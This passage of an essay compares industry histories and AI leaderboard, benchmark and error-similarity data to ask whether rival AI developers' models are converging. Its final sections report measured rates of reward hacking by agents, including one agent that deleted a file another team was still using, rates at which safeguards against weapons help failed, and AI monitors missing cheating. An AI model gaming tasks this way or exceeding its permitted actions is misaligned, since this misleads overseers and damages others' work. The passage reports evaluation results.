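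Drug firms still ended up with similar products. In another chapter of the same book, Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton followed 100 drugs launched in Britain in 19 narrow classes. By the 1990s, the second drug in a class arrived an average of two years after the first, and the third followed a year later. Both gaps had been shrinking for three decades.

Two years is too little time to copy a finished drug. Glaxo had to run several stages of development at once to get its ulcer drug Zantac to market in five years instead of the usual ten. A company that released a rival drug two years after the first had almost certainly started work before the first went on sale. It may have followed the same science, or learned of the leader's plans from patents and conferences. Similarly, an AI developer that matches a new capability sooner than it could have built or copied it after release must already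 have been working on it.

Later drugs also became less expensive relative to the market leader. Between 1969 and 1979, 14 of the 21 later drugs cost more than one and a half times as much as the leader at the time. Between 1990 and 1998, none of the 37 did, and 26 cost the same as the leader or less. This fits the theory that similar products bring prices down, although the timing alone can't show that crowding was the cause.

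John Sutton, whose theory of escalation explains why big spenders dominate some industries, studied whether drug firms that lead a line of research keep their lead. He listed the 50 best-selling drugs in 1960, 1973 and 1986 and sorted them into chemically related groups. In 19 of the 26 cases where a new best-seller joined an established group, the firm behind it had no best-seller in that group 13 years earlier. Sutton concludes that drug research resembles a lottery in which past winners have no special advantage.

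That may go a little too far. If one past winner were competing with 19 equally able outsiders in each of the 26 draws, we would expect past winners to take only one or two by luck. They took seven, although three of those were tetracyclines, a group of antibiotics that Sutton treats as a special case. Still, early success in a research line clearly didn't keep others out of it. If AI works the same way, a developer's strength in coding or mathematics may not last long enough to give it a stable capability profile.

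### Matching rivals' research budgets

Two large studies of listed American firms found more following of peers than Cockburn and Henderson did. *Do peer firms influence innovation?* (Machokoto, Gyimah and Ntim, 2021) covers 4,545 firms from 1968 to 2018. On average, a firm raised its research spending by about 4 per cent when its industry peers' spending rose by one standard deviation, and the response was stronger under competition. *Industry influence on firms' R&D and innovation* (Rind, Abbassi and colleagues, 2023) uses 54,393 annual records from 1991 to 2015 and found that firms followed their peers only where product competition was strong.

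These results may differ from the drug study's because the researchers measured different things. Two drug firms can match each other's total budgets but spend the money on different diseases. The matching would then appear in industry-level data but not in data on individual research programmes.

The industry studies are also more exposed to the reflection problem. Both try to solve it with instruments, which are outside influences that affect a firm only by changing its peers' spending. If the firm can also learn about its own prospects from the influence, the estimate will count its response to a shared opportunity as copying. Most influences on one firm are relevant to others in the same industry, so the size of the effect is less certain than the samples suggest.

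The studies disagree about why firms follow their peers. Rind and colleagues find no sign that firms copy because they think their peers are better informed. Machokoto and colleagues conclude that learning from peers is the main motive, because smaller and less profitable firms respond more than industry leaders do. But those firms may respond more because they have more to fear from a rival's new product, so the pattern fits rivalry about as well as learning.

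Both studies find that firms which follow their peers' spending tend to gain more patents, more valuable patents and a higher market value. Neither shows whether the firms' products became more alike. Rind and colleagues cite earlier work finding that American firms do research partly to differentiate their products from competitors'. An AI developer that doubles its budget because a rival did could use the money to catch up in coding or to get ahead in something else. These studies support the idea that rivals match each other's effort, but their products could still either converge or differentiate.

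### Firms that avoided their rivals' choices

In 1997, new 56K modems offered up to twice the old speed for downloading over a telephone line. Two groups of manufacturers, one led by US Robotics and the other by Rockwell, sold versions that performed equally well but didn't work together. A customer whose modem didn't match the internet provider's equipment got only the old speed. The industry expected everyone to settle on one version.

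In *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006) studied how more than 2,200 internet providers in 2,300 local calling areas chose between two competing standards for 56K modems. Providers in the same area split evenly between the standards more often than they would have by chance. Four providers choosing at random, for example, would split two and two 37.5 per cent of the time. A provider was also less likely to adopt a standard as more of its local competitors adopted it.

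Customers almost always connected through a local call, which gave the researchers many small markets to compare. Providers served different, partly overlapping sets of areas, and Augereau and colleagues used those differences to predict the competition each provider faced. This reduces the risk of confusing a rival's influence with local conditions. A local preference for one modem can't easily explain why a town's providers chose different ones, because it would have pushed them toward the same choice.

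Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that rivals differentiate to avoid competition. This left customers worse off, since sales stayed low until an international standards body introduced a third version that everyone adopted. But the two versions worked equally well and both were for sale, so providers gave up no quality by differing from their rivals. An AI developer that leaves the main line of research, by contrast, may end up with a worse model. In Dasgupta and Maskin's theory, that kind of disadvantage makes research too similar.

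The history of photocopiers suggests that access to the same technology need not produce the same product. In 1975 American regulators made Xerox license more than 5,000 patents on plain-paper copiers. Xerox's share of these machines in use fell from 100 per cent in the early 1970s to about 45 per cent by the mid-1980s. According to a study by Timothy Bresnahan that Gilbert describes, competitors that already sold an older kind of copier moved into high-speed machines, even though their sales networks suited small ones. Newcomers to copying, such as Savin and Ricoh, made small machines, while Xerox sold every type.

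Bresnahan argued that copier makers spread out because they preferred to destroy another firm's profits rather than their own. A young AI company has no older product to protect, so this reason applies more to Google, whose chatbot may take users from its search engine. Gilbert also warns that the microprocessor arrived during the same period and changed what copiers could do.

### Leaders and laggards in disk drives

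The disk-drive industry is better evidence about capability level, because firms competed heavily on one measure, how much data fits on a given area of disk. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunity, shortages of finance and the turnover of firms. The likely reason, according to the forum post *is ai like disk drives*, is that a leader that improves its drive mostly keeps the customers it has, whereas a trailing firm that overtakes it can win customers from all its rivals.

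The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when there were many entrants. That supports Lerner's interpretation, since rivalry should matter less in both situations. But a trailing firm can also improve by adopting what the leader has already shown to work, which is probably easier than advancing the state of the art. A higher rate of innovation among laggards therefore doesn't prove that they tried harder.

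Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, cite Lerner's finding that firms just behind the leaders tended to close the gap, while those further back were more likely to leave the industry. Such exits can make convergence look stronger than it is. Suppose the leader scores 100 and two rivals score 90 and 40. If the weakest leaves, the average gap to the leader falls from 35 points to 10, although nobody has improved. A ranking of AI models that includes only current competitors could overstate convergence in the same way.

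Employees also carried know-how to new firms. Franco and Filson cite a count of about 40 disk-drive firms founded over 20 years by former employees of existing firms, roughly a quarter of all entrants. Seven descended from one company, Shugart, including the four largest American suppliers of drives to computer makers in 1991. Similarly, in AI, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Established disk-drive makers also moved slowly because they feared taking sales from their existing products. Igami studied manufacturers between 1981 and 1998 and estimated that this fear explains at least 51 per cent of the delay between new entrants' innovations and theirs. Firms that were behind may therefore have had an advantage partly because they had little to lose. AI developers replace their own models so often that this fear can't be holding them back much.

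### More rivals and quicker projects

Competition can also change which projects firms choose. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that rivals crowd onto projects they can finish quickly, even when slower ones are worth more. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6, but each loses half its value if it comes second. Society gets 13 (10 + 3) if the vaccine comes first and 11 (6 + 5) if the treatment does.

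Suppose the treatment is twice as quick to find as the vaccine, firms don't mind waiting, and all of them start on the vaccine. With two firms, each expects a payoff of 6.5 and would get only 6.2 by switching to the treatment. With four, each expects 3.25 and would get 3.35 by switching. A firm with many rivals has little chance of winning the second prize as well, so it goes after the one it can win soonest. Extra firms can therefore lead all firms to the same quick project, whereas in Letina's theory they add variety.

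Bryan and colleagues applied the idea to drug research on Covid-19 in the first half of 2020, when hundreds of projects began within months and large government subsidies had barely started. They estimate that the best allocation for society would have put 74 per cent more firms on vaccines and 17 per cent more on new compounds. If firms could earn the full social value of what they invent, most of the vaccine gap would close, leaving 10.2 per cent. Low rewards for vaccines therefore mattered more than racing did.

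Nobody observed the better allocation, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions. The mechanism is still plausible for AI. A developer with several close competitors may prefer an improvement it can release next month to a new architecture that might take three years, and its competitors have the same incentive.

### Which industries resemble AI

Sutton uses large passenger jets as his example of an industry that a few big spenders are bound to dominate. Buyers mostly want the lowest cost per passenger mile, so a better jet takes customers from every rival, while a better drug takes customers only from drugs for the same illness. The comparison below is approximate.

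| Industry | Cost of entry | Ease of copying | Product turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jets | Very high | Low | Slow |
| Drugs | High | Patents block exact copies but not similar drugs | Slow |
| Copiers after 1975 | Moderate | High, because Xerox had to license its patents | Moderate |
| Disk drives | Low enough for former employees to enter | High, because staff took know-how with them | Fast |
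| 56K internet service | Low | High, because both versions were for sale | Fast |
| Frontier AI models | Very high | Fairly high, through publications, staff and rivals' outputs | Fast |

Frontier AI is expensive to enter, as jets were, but its products are copied and replaced quickly, as disk drives were. A trailing developer that can pay for large training runs has a good chance of catching up, as disk drive firms that were only slightly behind did. One that can't will probably drop out or move to a specialised market. A small number of developers are therefore quite likely to crowd together.

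The history of disk drives is much less useful for predicting capability profiles than that of modems and copiers, because disk-drive buyers broadly agreed that more storage was better. In the modem and copier industries, firms with access to the same technology served different customers. AI developers could do the same if their customers want different things from a model and if specialising doesn't reduce quality much.

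## Leaderboards and benchmarks: are AI models becoming equally good?

Disk-drive makers competed on storage density, but AI models have no comparable physical measure. The nearest thing to a common scale is the Arena rating, which comes from users' blind votes between two models' answers. The LM Arena site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

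Only the gap between two ratings carries any information. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the formula that turns it into a probability. A model that leads by D points should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 10 points gives a 51 per cent chance of winning, an edge few users would notice. A lead of 100 points gives a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent.

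Overall ratings can reveal crowding but not monoculture, because models with opposite strengths can have the same overall rating. Raman and colleagues point out that one rating per model generally can't reproduce the models' chances of winning in every category.

### The leading developers

OpenAI started far ahead, with its best model rated 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's rated 1,117, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. With that gap, OpenAI's model would win about three quarters of comparisons between the two. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. But OpenAI's newest model was by then rated 154 points above the original GPT-4 and would beat it 71 per cent of the time, so developers that had passed GPT-4 had not necessarily caught up with OpenAI.

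The table gives the rating of each developer's best model. The 2024 ratings come from Korinek and Vipra, and the 2026 ratings come from Stanford HAI. The two sources may have used different versions of the ratings, so only the gaps within a column are comparable.

| Developer | November 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,340 | 1,481 |
| Google | 1,303 | 1,494 |
| xAI | 1,290 | 1,495 |
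| Anthropic | 1,286 | 1,503 |
| Meta | 1,267 | 1,335 |

The same four developers lead both columns, but OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places, with OpenAI falling from first to fourth. The leader's chance of beating the fourth-placed model fell from 58 to 53 per cent. The gap may not have narrowed steadily. Stanford HAI says the top four models spanned about 97 points in its previous annual report, compared with 54 points in Korinek and Vipra's table.

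Meta, by contrast, fell from 73 points behind the leader to 168, but it recovered quickly. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. This index combines results from many benchmarks and doesn't rely on votes. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159, 157 and 156 in May 2026, and the margins of error overlapped. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the four developers were within four months of one another. The leaders are therefore close on two quite different measures.

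The lead also changes often. Arena's top place changed 21 times in the 39 months to July 2026, according to the Chinese news feature *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026). The average stay at the top was under two months, and the longest was five months.

### The rest of the field

The broadest data on crowding come from Raman and colleagues, who followed 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, the gap to the 20th by 61 per cent and the gap to the 50th by 66 per cent.

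A longer list can produce this pattern by itself. If 50 models are evenly spread over 500 points, the 10th is 92 points behind the leader. With 100 models over the same range, it is only 45 behind. Some of the extra models may also be variants from one developer. Raman and colleagues therefore counted developers as well, and found that the number within 100 points of the leader had grown by a factor of 2.4 and the number within 200 points by a factor of 1.4. New entrants could have raised these counts too, so the percentages probably exaggerate how much any one developer has caught up. Either way, buyers now have more alternatives close to the frontier.

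The paper also examines 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For every additional 10 points the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new model improved by 4.8 points more in that category. This relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among the weaker models.

Regression to the mean could create some of this pattern. If unlucky votes make an old model's coding rating 10 points too low, its gap to the leader looks 10 points too large, and so does its successor's improvement. Raman and colleagues used Arena's own estimates of rating error to remove this effect, and the result fell only from 4.9 points to 4.8. They also split 116,257 votes from 2025 randomly in half and rated the same models from each half. Any "improvement" between the halves had to be chance, and an extra 10 points of deficit predicted only about 1 extra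 point of improvement.

Luck in training could still explain the pattern, since these checks only deal with luck in the votes. A developer might release a model that really is worse at coding than its models usually are, then return to its usual level with the next one, regardless of its rivals. One of the paper's results fits this explanation fairly well. When Raman and colleagues separated the two sides of the gap, a weaker old model predicted more improvement but a stronger rival did not. If developers were chasing rivals, a stronger rival should also predict more improvement, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

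The calculation also includes a separate typical rate of improvement for each developer in each category. It therefore measures how quickly a developer returns to its usual distance from the leader, but doesn't show that this distance is shrinking, since a developer can recover from every bad release and still trail in the same skill for years.

### Strengths that last

Raman and colleagues isolate capability profiles by taking a developer's rating in each category and subtracting the developer's overall strength and the category's general level. Suppose a developer averages 1,480 across all categories, and developers' coding ratings are on average 20 points higher than their overall ratings. The developer's expected coding rating is 1,500. If its actual rating is 1,515, the remainder is +15, so it is relatively strong at coding. They do this for eight categories, including mathematics, creative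 writing and instruction following.

Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 had a remainder with the same sign in all eleven quarters. For example, Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. (Anthropic could still have had the best English rating, since the comparison is with its own overall level.) If the signs were coin tosses, about one combination in a thousand would have the same sign every quarter. That figure is too low, because the same model can remain a developer's best for several quarters. But even if each developer had only five independent models in that time, chance would produce only six or seven such combinations.

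Some developers also have similar strengths. OpenAI and Anthropic are both relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests, while Google and Meta are stronger in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics. A buyer who wants different strengths may therefore gain more by switching from OpenAI to Google than to Anthropic.

Raman and colleagues find little sign of a profile common to all developers, because pairs of profiles are on average no more alike than randomly shuffled ones. But subtracting each category's average across developers nearly guarantees this result. If every developer trained heavily on code and neglected poetry, the subtraction would remove their shared strength in coding as if it were a feature of the category. The values left over must average zero across developers in each category.

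Models from different developers do share some weaknesses. Stanford HAI reports that an AI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet even the best model tested on reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people.

The size of the remainders is more informative about monoculture, because the remainders would be zero if all profiles were the same. Raman and colleagues found that this size rose and then fell. The fall also appears among developers present in every quarter, so newcomers don't account for it. Developers seem to be keeping some of their relative strengths while those strengths shrink. A lasting advantage can also be too small to be useful, since a 10-point lead gives little more than an even chance of winning a comparison.

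Use of the models has also become less concentrated. The paper matches Arena ratings with traffic on the intermediary OpenRouter and finds that models within 150 points of the top-rated model handle 70 per cent of tokens. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models in use rose by a factor of 2.4 and the effective number of developers by a factor of 2.7. The effective number is the number of models or developers with equal shares that would give the same concentration. If one developer has 80 per cent of traffic and four have 5 per cent each, it is about 1.5, and if all five have equal shares, it is 5. Traffic would spread like this if users were matching models to different kinds of work, but also if they thought the models were interchangeable and chose whichever was cheapest at the time.

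### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the best open-weight model on Arena trailed the best closed model by 174 points in May 2023, 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. With a 49-point lead, the closed model would be expected to win about 57 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The index also expresses this gap as 3.4 per cent, but that percentage is not meaningful because Arena ratings have no natural zero.

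Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in time. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

Four months is close to the lowest lag the data support. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is clearly better, so noisier scores make the lag look shorter. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Tests of particular skills give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven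 months in a test of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, named for early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a closed developer takes the lead with an advance, and others then work out how it was done. According to SemiAnalysis, the time open-weight developers took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next.

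This is compatible with Epoch's longer lag, because the two organisations measure different things. By the time an open-weight developer matches the first closed model of an era, the closed developers have usually released better ones. Three eras also provide only two halvings, which is weak evidence of a trend. The cycle is more convincing, because the Arena gap also closed in 2024 and then reopened. The measured gap will therefore be very different just after an advance than a year later.

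In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance, because that hides which capabilities the models have. For example, 心怡 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered Arena's front-end coding ranking in first place in July 2026, although open-weight models were still behind overall.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

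Benchmarks can make models look equally good when they aren't. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, the test is saturated, and the best model can't score much higher than the rest. Stanford HAI reports that tests designed to stay challenging for years are now saturated within months.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are much further from the maximum. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable's odds of success, 41.3 to 58.7, are about 2.65 times Astra's. The first row of the table shows the reported scores, and the other rows are hypothetical examples of how the same advantage in odds would look on easier tests.

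| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 41% | 20 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 80% | 91% | 11 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

Someone who saw only the results of the easiest test would conclude that the two models were nearly equal. Mistakes in the answer key make the models harder still to tell apart, because even a perfect model loses marks when the official answer is wrong.

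A test can also be so hard that it hides differences between models. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, so no two agents could be more than 2.5 points apart. Part of the gap that opened over the following year may have already existed, but the test was too hard to show it. Models that all fall below a pass mark aren't necessarily equally good either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

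But saturation can't explain all the convergence. Stanford HAI found scores between 60 and 90 per cent in tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Those scores left room for improvement, yet the top 15 models were sometimes only 3 points apart.

The Remote Labor Index result is also weaker evidence of a gap between developers than it first appears. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21 per cent, the same as GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model within a company matters as much as the choice of company. Later the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported another difficult test, in which the newest models tried 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Even the top models therefore differ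 in what they do well, though with fewer than 20 tasks per field on average, a few results could change a model's apparent strengths.

Arena has no maximum score, but it can still saturate, though less visibly. When both answers to an ordinary request are correct, visitors choose by tone or length, or almost at random. The chance of winning then moves towards 50 per cent and all the gaps shrink, including the differences between categories. This may explain some of the recent decline in specialisation. If so, the models' abilities have converged less than their ratings.

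Developers can also train for the test. Stanford HAI cites research showing that extra data from Arena-style comparisons improves results on Arena-based tests, and that developers who can try several versions privately gain an advantage by publishing the best. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to climb rankings, which Meta disputed. If trailing developers do more of this than the leaders, the gap in public scores will be narrower than the real gap in capability. Epoch AI suspects this is true of open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

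### Models that the public can't use

Leaderboards include only models that developers allow people to test. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, and did not release a model of that class to the general public until June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Until then, public rankings could include only Anthropic's weaker models.

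Restrictions can distort measurements of a model's relative strengths as well as its overall capability. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is open only to approved organisations. Testing Fable, the public version, in those fields may partly measure Anthropic's restrictions rather than the model's ability.

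If only the leading developer delays its releases, its real lead is larger than public rankings show. If every developer waited three months before releasing a model, the rankings would show the true order three months late, but the gaps would be about right. At the frontier's recent pace, each month of delay by closed developers alone adds a little over 1 point to the real gap on Epoch's index, so with a three-month delay, open-weight models would trail by more than 11 points rather than the public 8.

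Some signs suggest that leading developers keep improvements in reserve. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place on Arena, for example when Google overtook it in August 2024. An update released so soon was probably almost ready beforehand, in which case the ranking that put OpenAI second understated its position. This matters much more to a rival deciding whether it can still win the race than to a buyer, who can choose only among released models.

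## Do rival AI models give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

Leaderboards don't show whether models with equal scores get the same questions wrong, which matters to a company that uses one model to check another's work.

### Measuring shared mistakes

As in the earlier example, two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be wrong on 4 per cent of questions if their errors are independent. If every question has four options and each model spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong ones, they will choose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, or on about 1.3 per cent of all questions. The table compares this pair with two other hypothetical pairs with the same accuracy.

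| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Only one right | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4% | 0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 6% | 20% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |

A user who compares the two models' answers will notice a problem whenever they differ. Errors are more dangerous when both models give the same wrong answer, because comparing the answers doesn't reveal them. These shared errors, shown in the fourth row, are more than four times as common in the second pair as in the first.

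The last two rows give two measures of similarity. One is how often the models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The other is CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer, which here is 64 + 1.3 = 65.3 per cent. The second pair agrees on 76 per cent of questions, so its CAPA is 0.107/0.347, or 0.31. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

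The two measures can give very different results. If two models are both wrong on only 4 per cent of questions, and always choose the same wrong answer on those questions, their agreement on errors is 100 per cent but their CAPA is only 0.08.

### Stronger models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the first measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance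 would predict.

Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on their errors by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors over 13 points more often than two average models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so counting developers can overstate the number of independent models.

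Goel and colleagues found a similar trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Errors were more alike in the more accurate groups. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend doesn't arise simply because strong models agree on the right answers. But both studies drew on Hugging Face's leaderboard, so they aren't fully independent evidence. The models in both are also much weaker than today's.

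The chance baseline is also too low, because multiple-choice tests often include a tempting wrong answer that many human test-takers would choose too. Mistakes in the answer key may also create some of the trend. Two models that can correctly answer 90 per cent of the questions would both miss about 1 per cent by chance. If 2 per cent of the official answers were wrong, then on more than half of the questions where both models were marked wrong, both would have been right. A faulty key would affect weaker models' results less, because they make many more real errors. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the trend but doesn't rule out the answer key.

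Shared judgements can have serious effects even when buyers choose different models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of the gap is necessarily harmful.

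### Open-ended answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real conversations, where multiple-choice questions are rare. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists with the cosine measure that Raman and colleagues apply to capability scores. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

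Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also wrote the same motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models made by Alibaba, so this isn't evidence about rivals.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

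In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of pairs of answers scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the share expected for different ideas. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the result mainly shows that models repeat themselves. Average scores between different models start at about the level of two different ideas, which makes them much weaker evidence that rival models produce the same ideas.

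Comparing the ideas themselves is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4 per cent. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) Among answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90 per cent used a river. Rival developers' models clearly favour the same image, though answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics in the new test.

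People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may just be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare the two and found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do, which suggests the similarity doesn't come only from how people write.

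Similar first answers also don't prove that models lack other ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers then fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A business can therefore get less predictable writing by changing its instructions, but perhaps not a much wider range of ideas.

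### Where models behave differently

Models differ more when a request forces them to choose between two values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated hundreds of thousands of such requests and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, and the model has to choose between complying and warning that the promise may be false. An Anthropic model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6.

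At least two of 12 models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000. The first figure is less striking because only one of the 66 possible pairs of models had to disagree for a request to count. The researchers designed the requests to be divisive, so the figures don't show how often models would disagree in ordinary use.

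The models' disagreements often depended on which company had developed them. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini put more weight on emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models favoured efficiency. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse a sensitive request outright, while Claude models usually gave some explanation. These differences are partly horizontal, since one user may want a brisk answer and another a sympathetic one. But models from the same developer also disagreed with each other. OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, and Anthropic's five did so on 20,790.

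Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds an illegitimate way to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and the researchers run each version of a scenario five times. The table combines Gray Swan's results with those from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

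| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's methods matter. But two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, differed by nearly as much as the models that cheated most and least. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's honesty by its developer alone.

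Small gaps in the table may mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. One scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, though it could not explain scores above 50 per cent. The scores also depend on how much cheating is detected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the institute's estimates of cheating as lower bounds because its AI monitor can miss cases.

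How different two models seem also depends on the test. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. When Gray Swan tested attempts to get the models' help with weapons, Neon's safeguards failed in 5.7 per cent of attempts for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological weapons, compared with 1.4 and 2.9 per cent for Astra's. Few legitimate customers want a model that cheats or helps to make weapons, so these are mostly differences in quality ("vertical" differences) rather than taste.

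### Is competition the cause?

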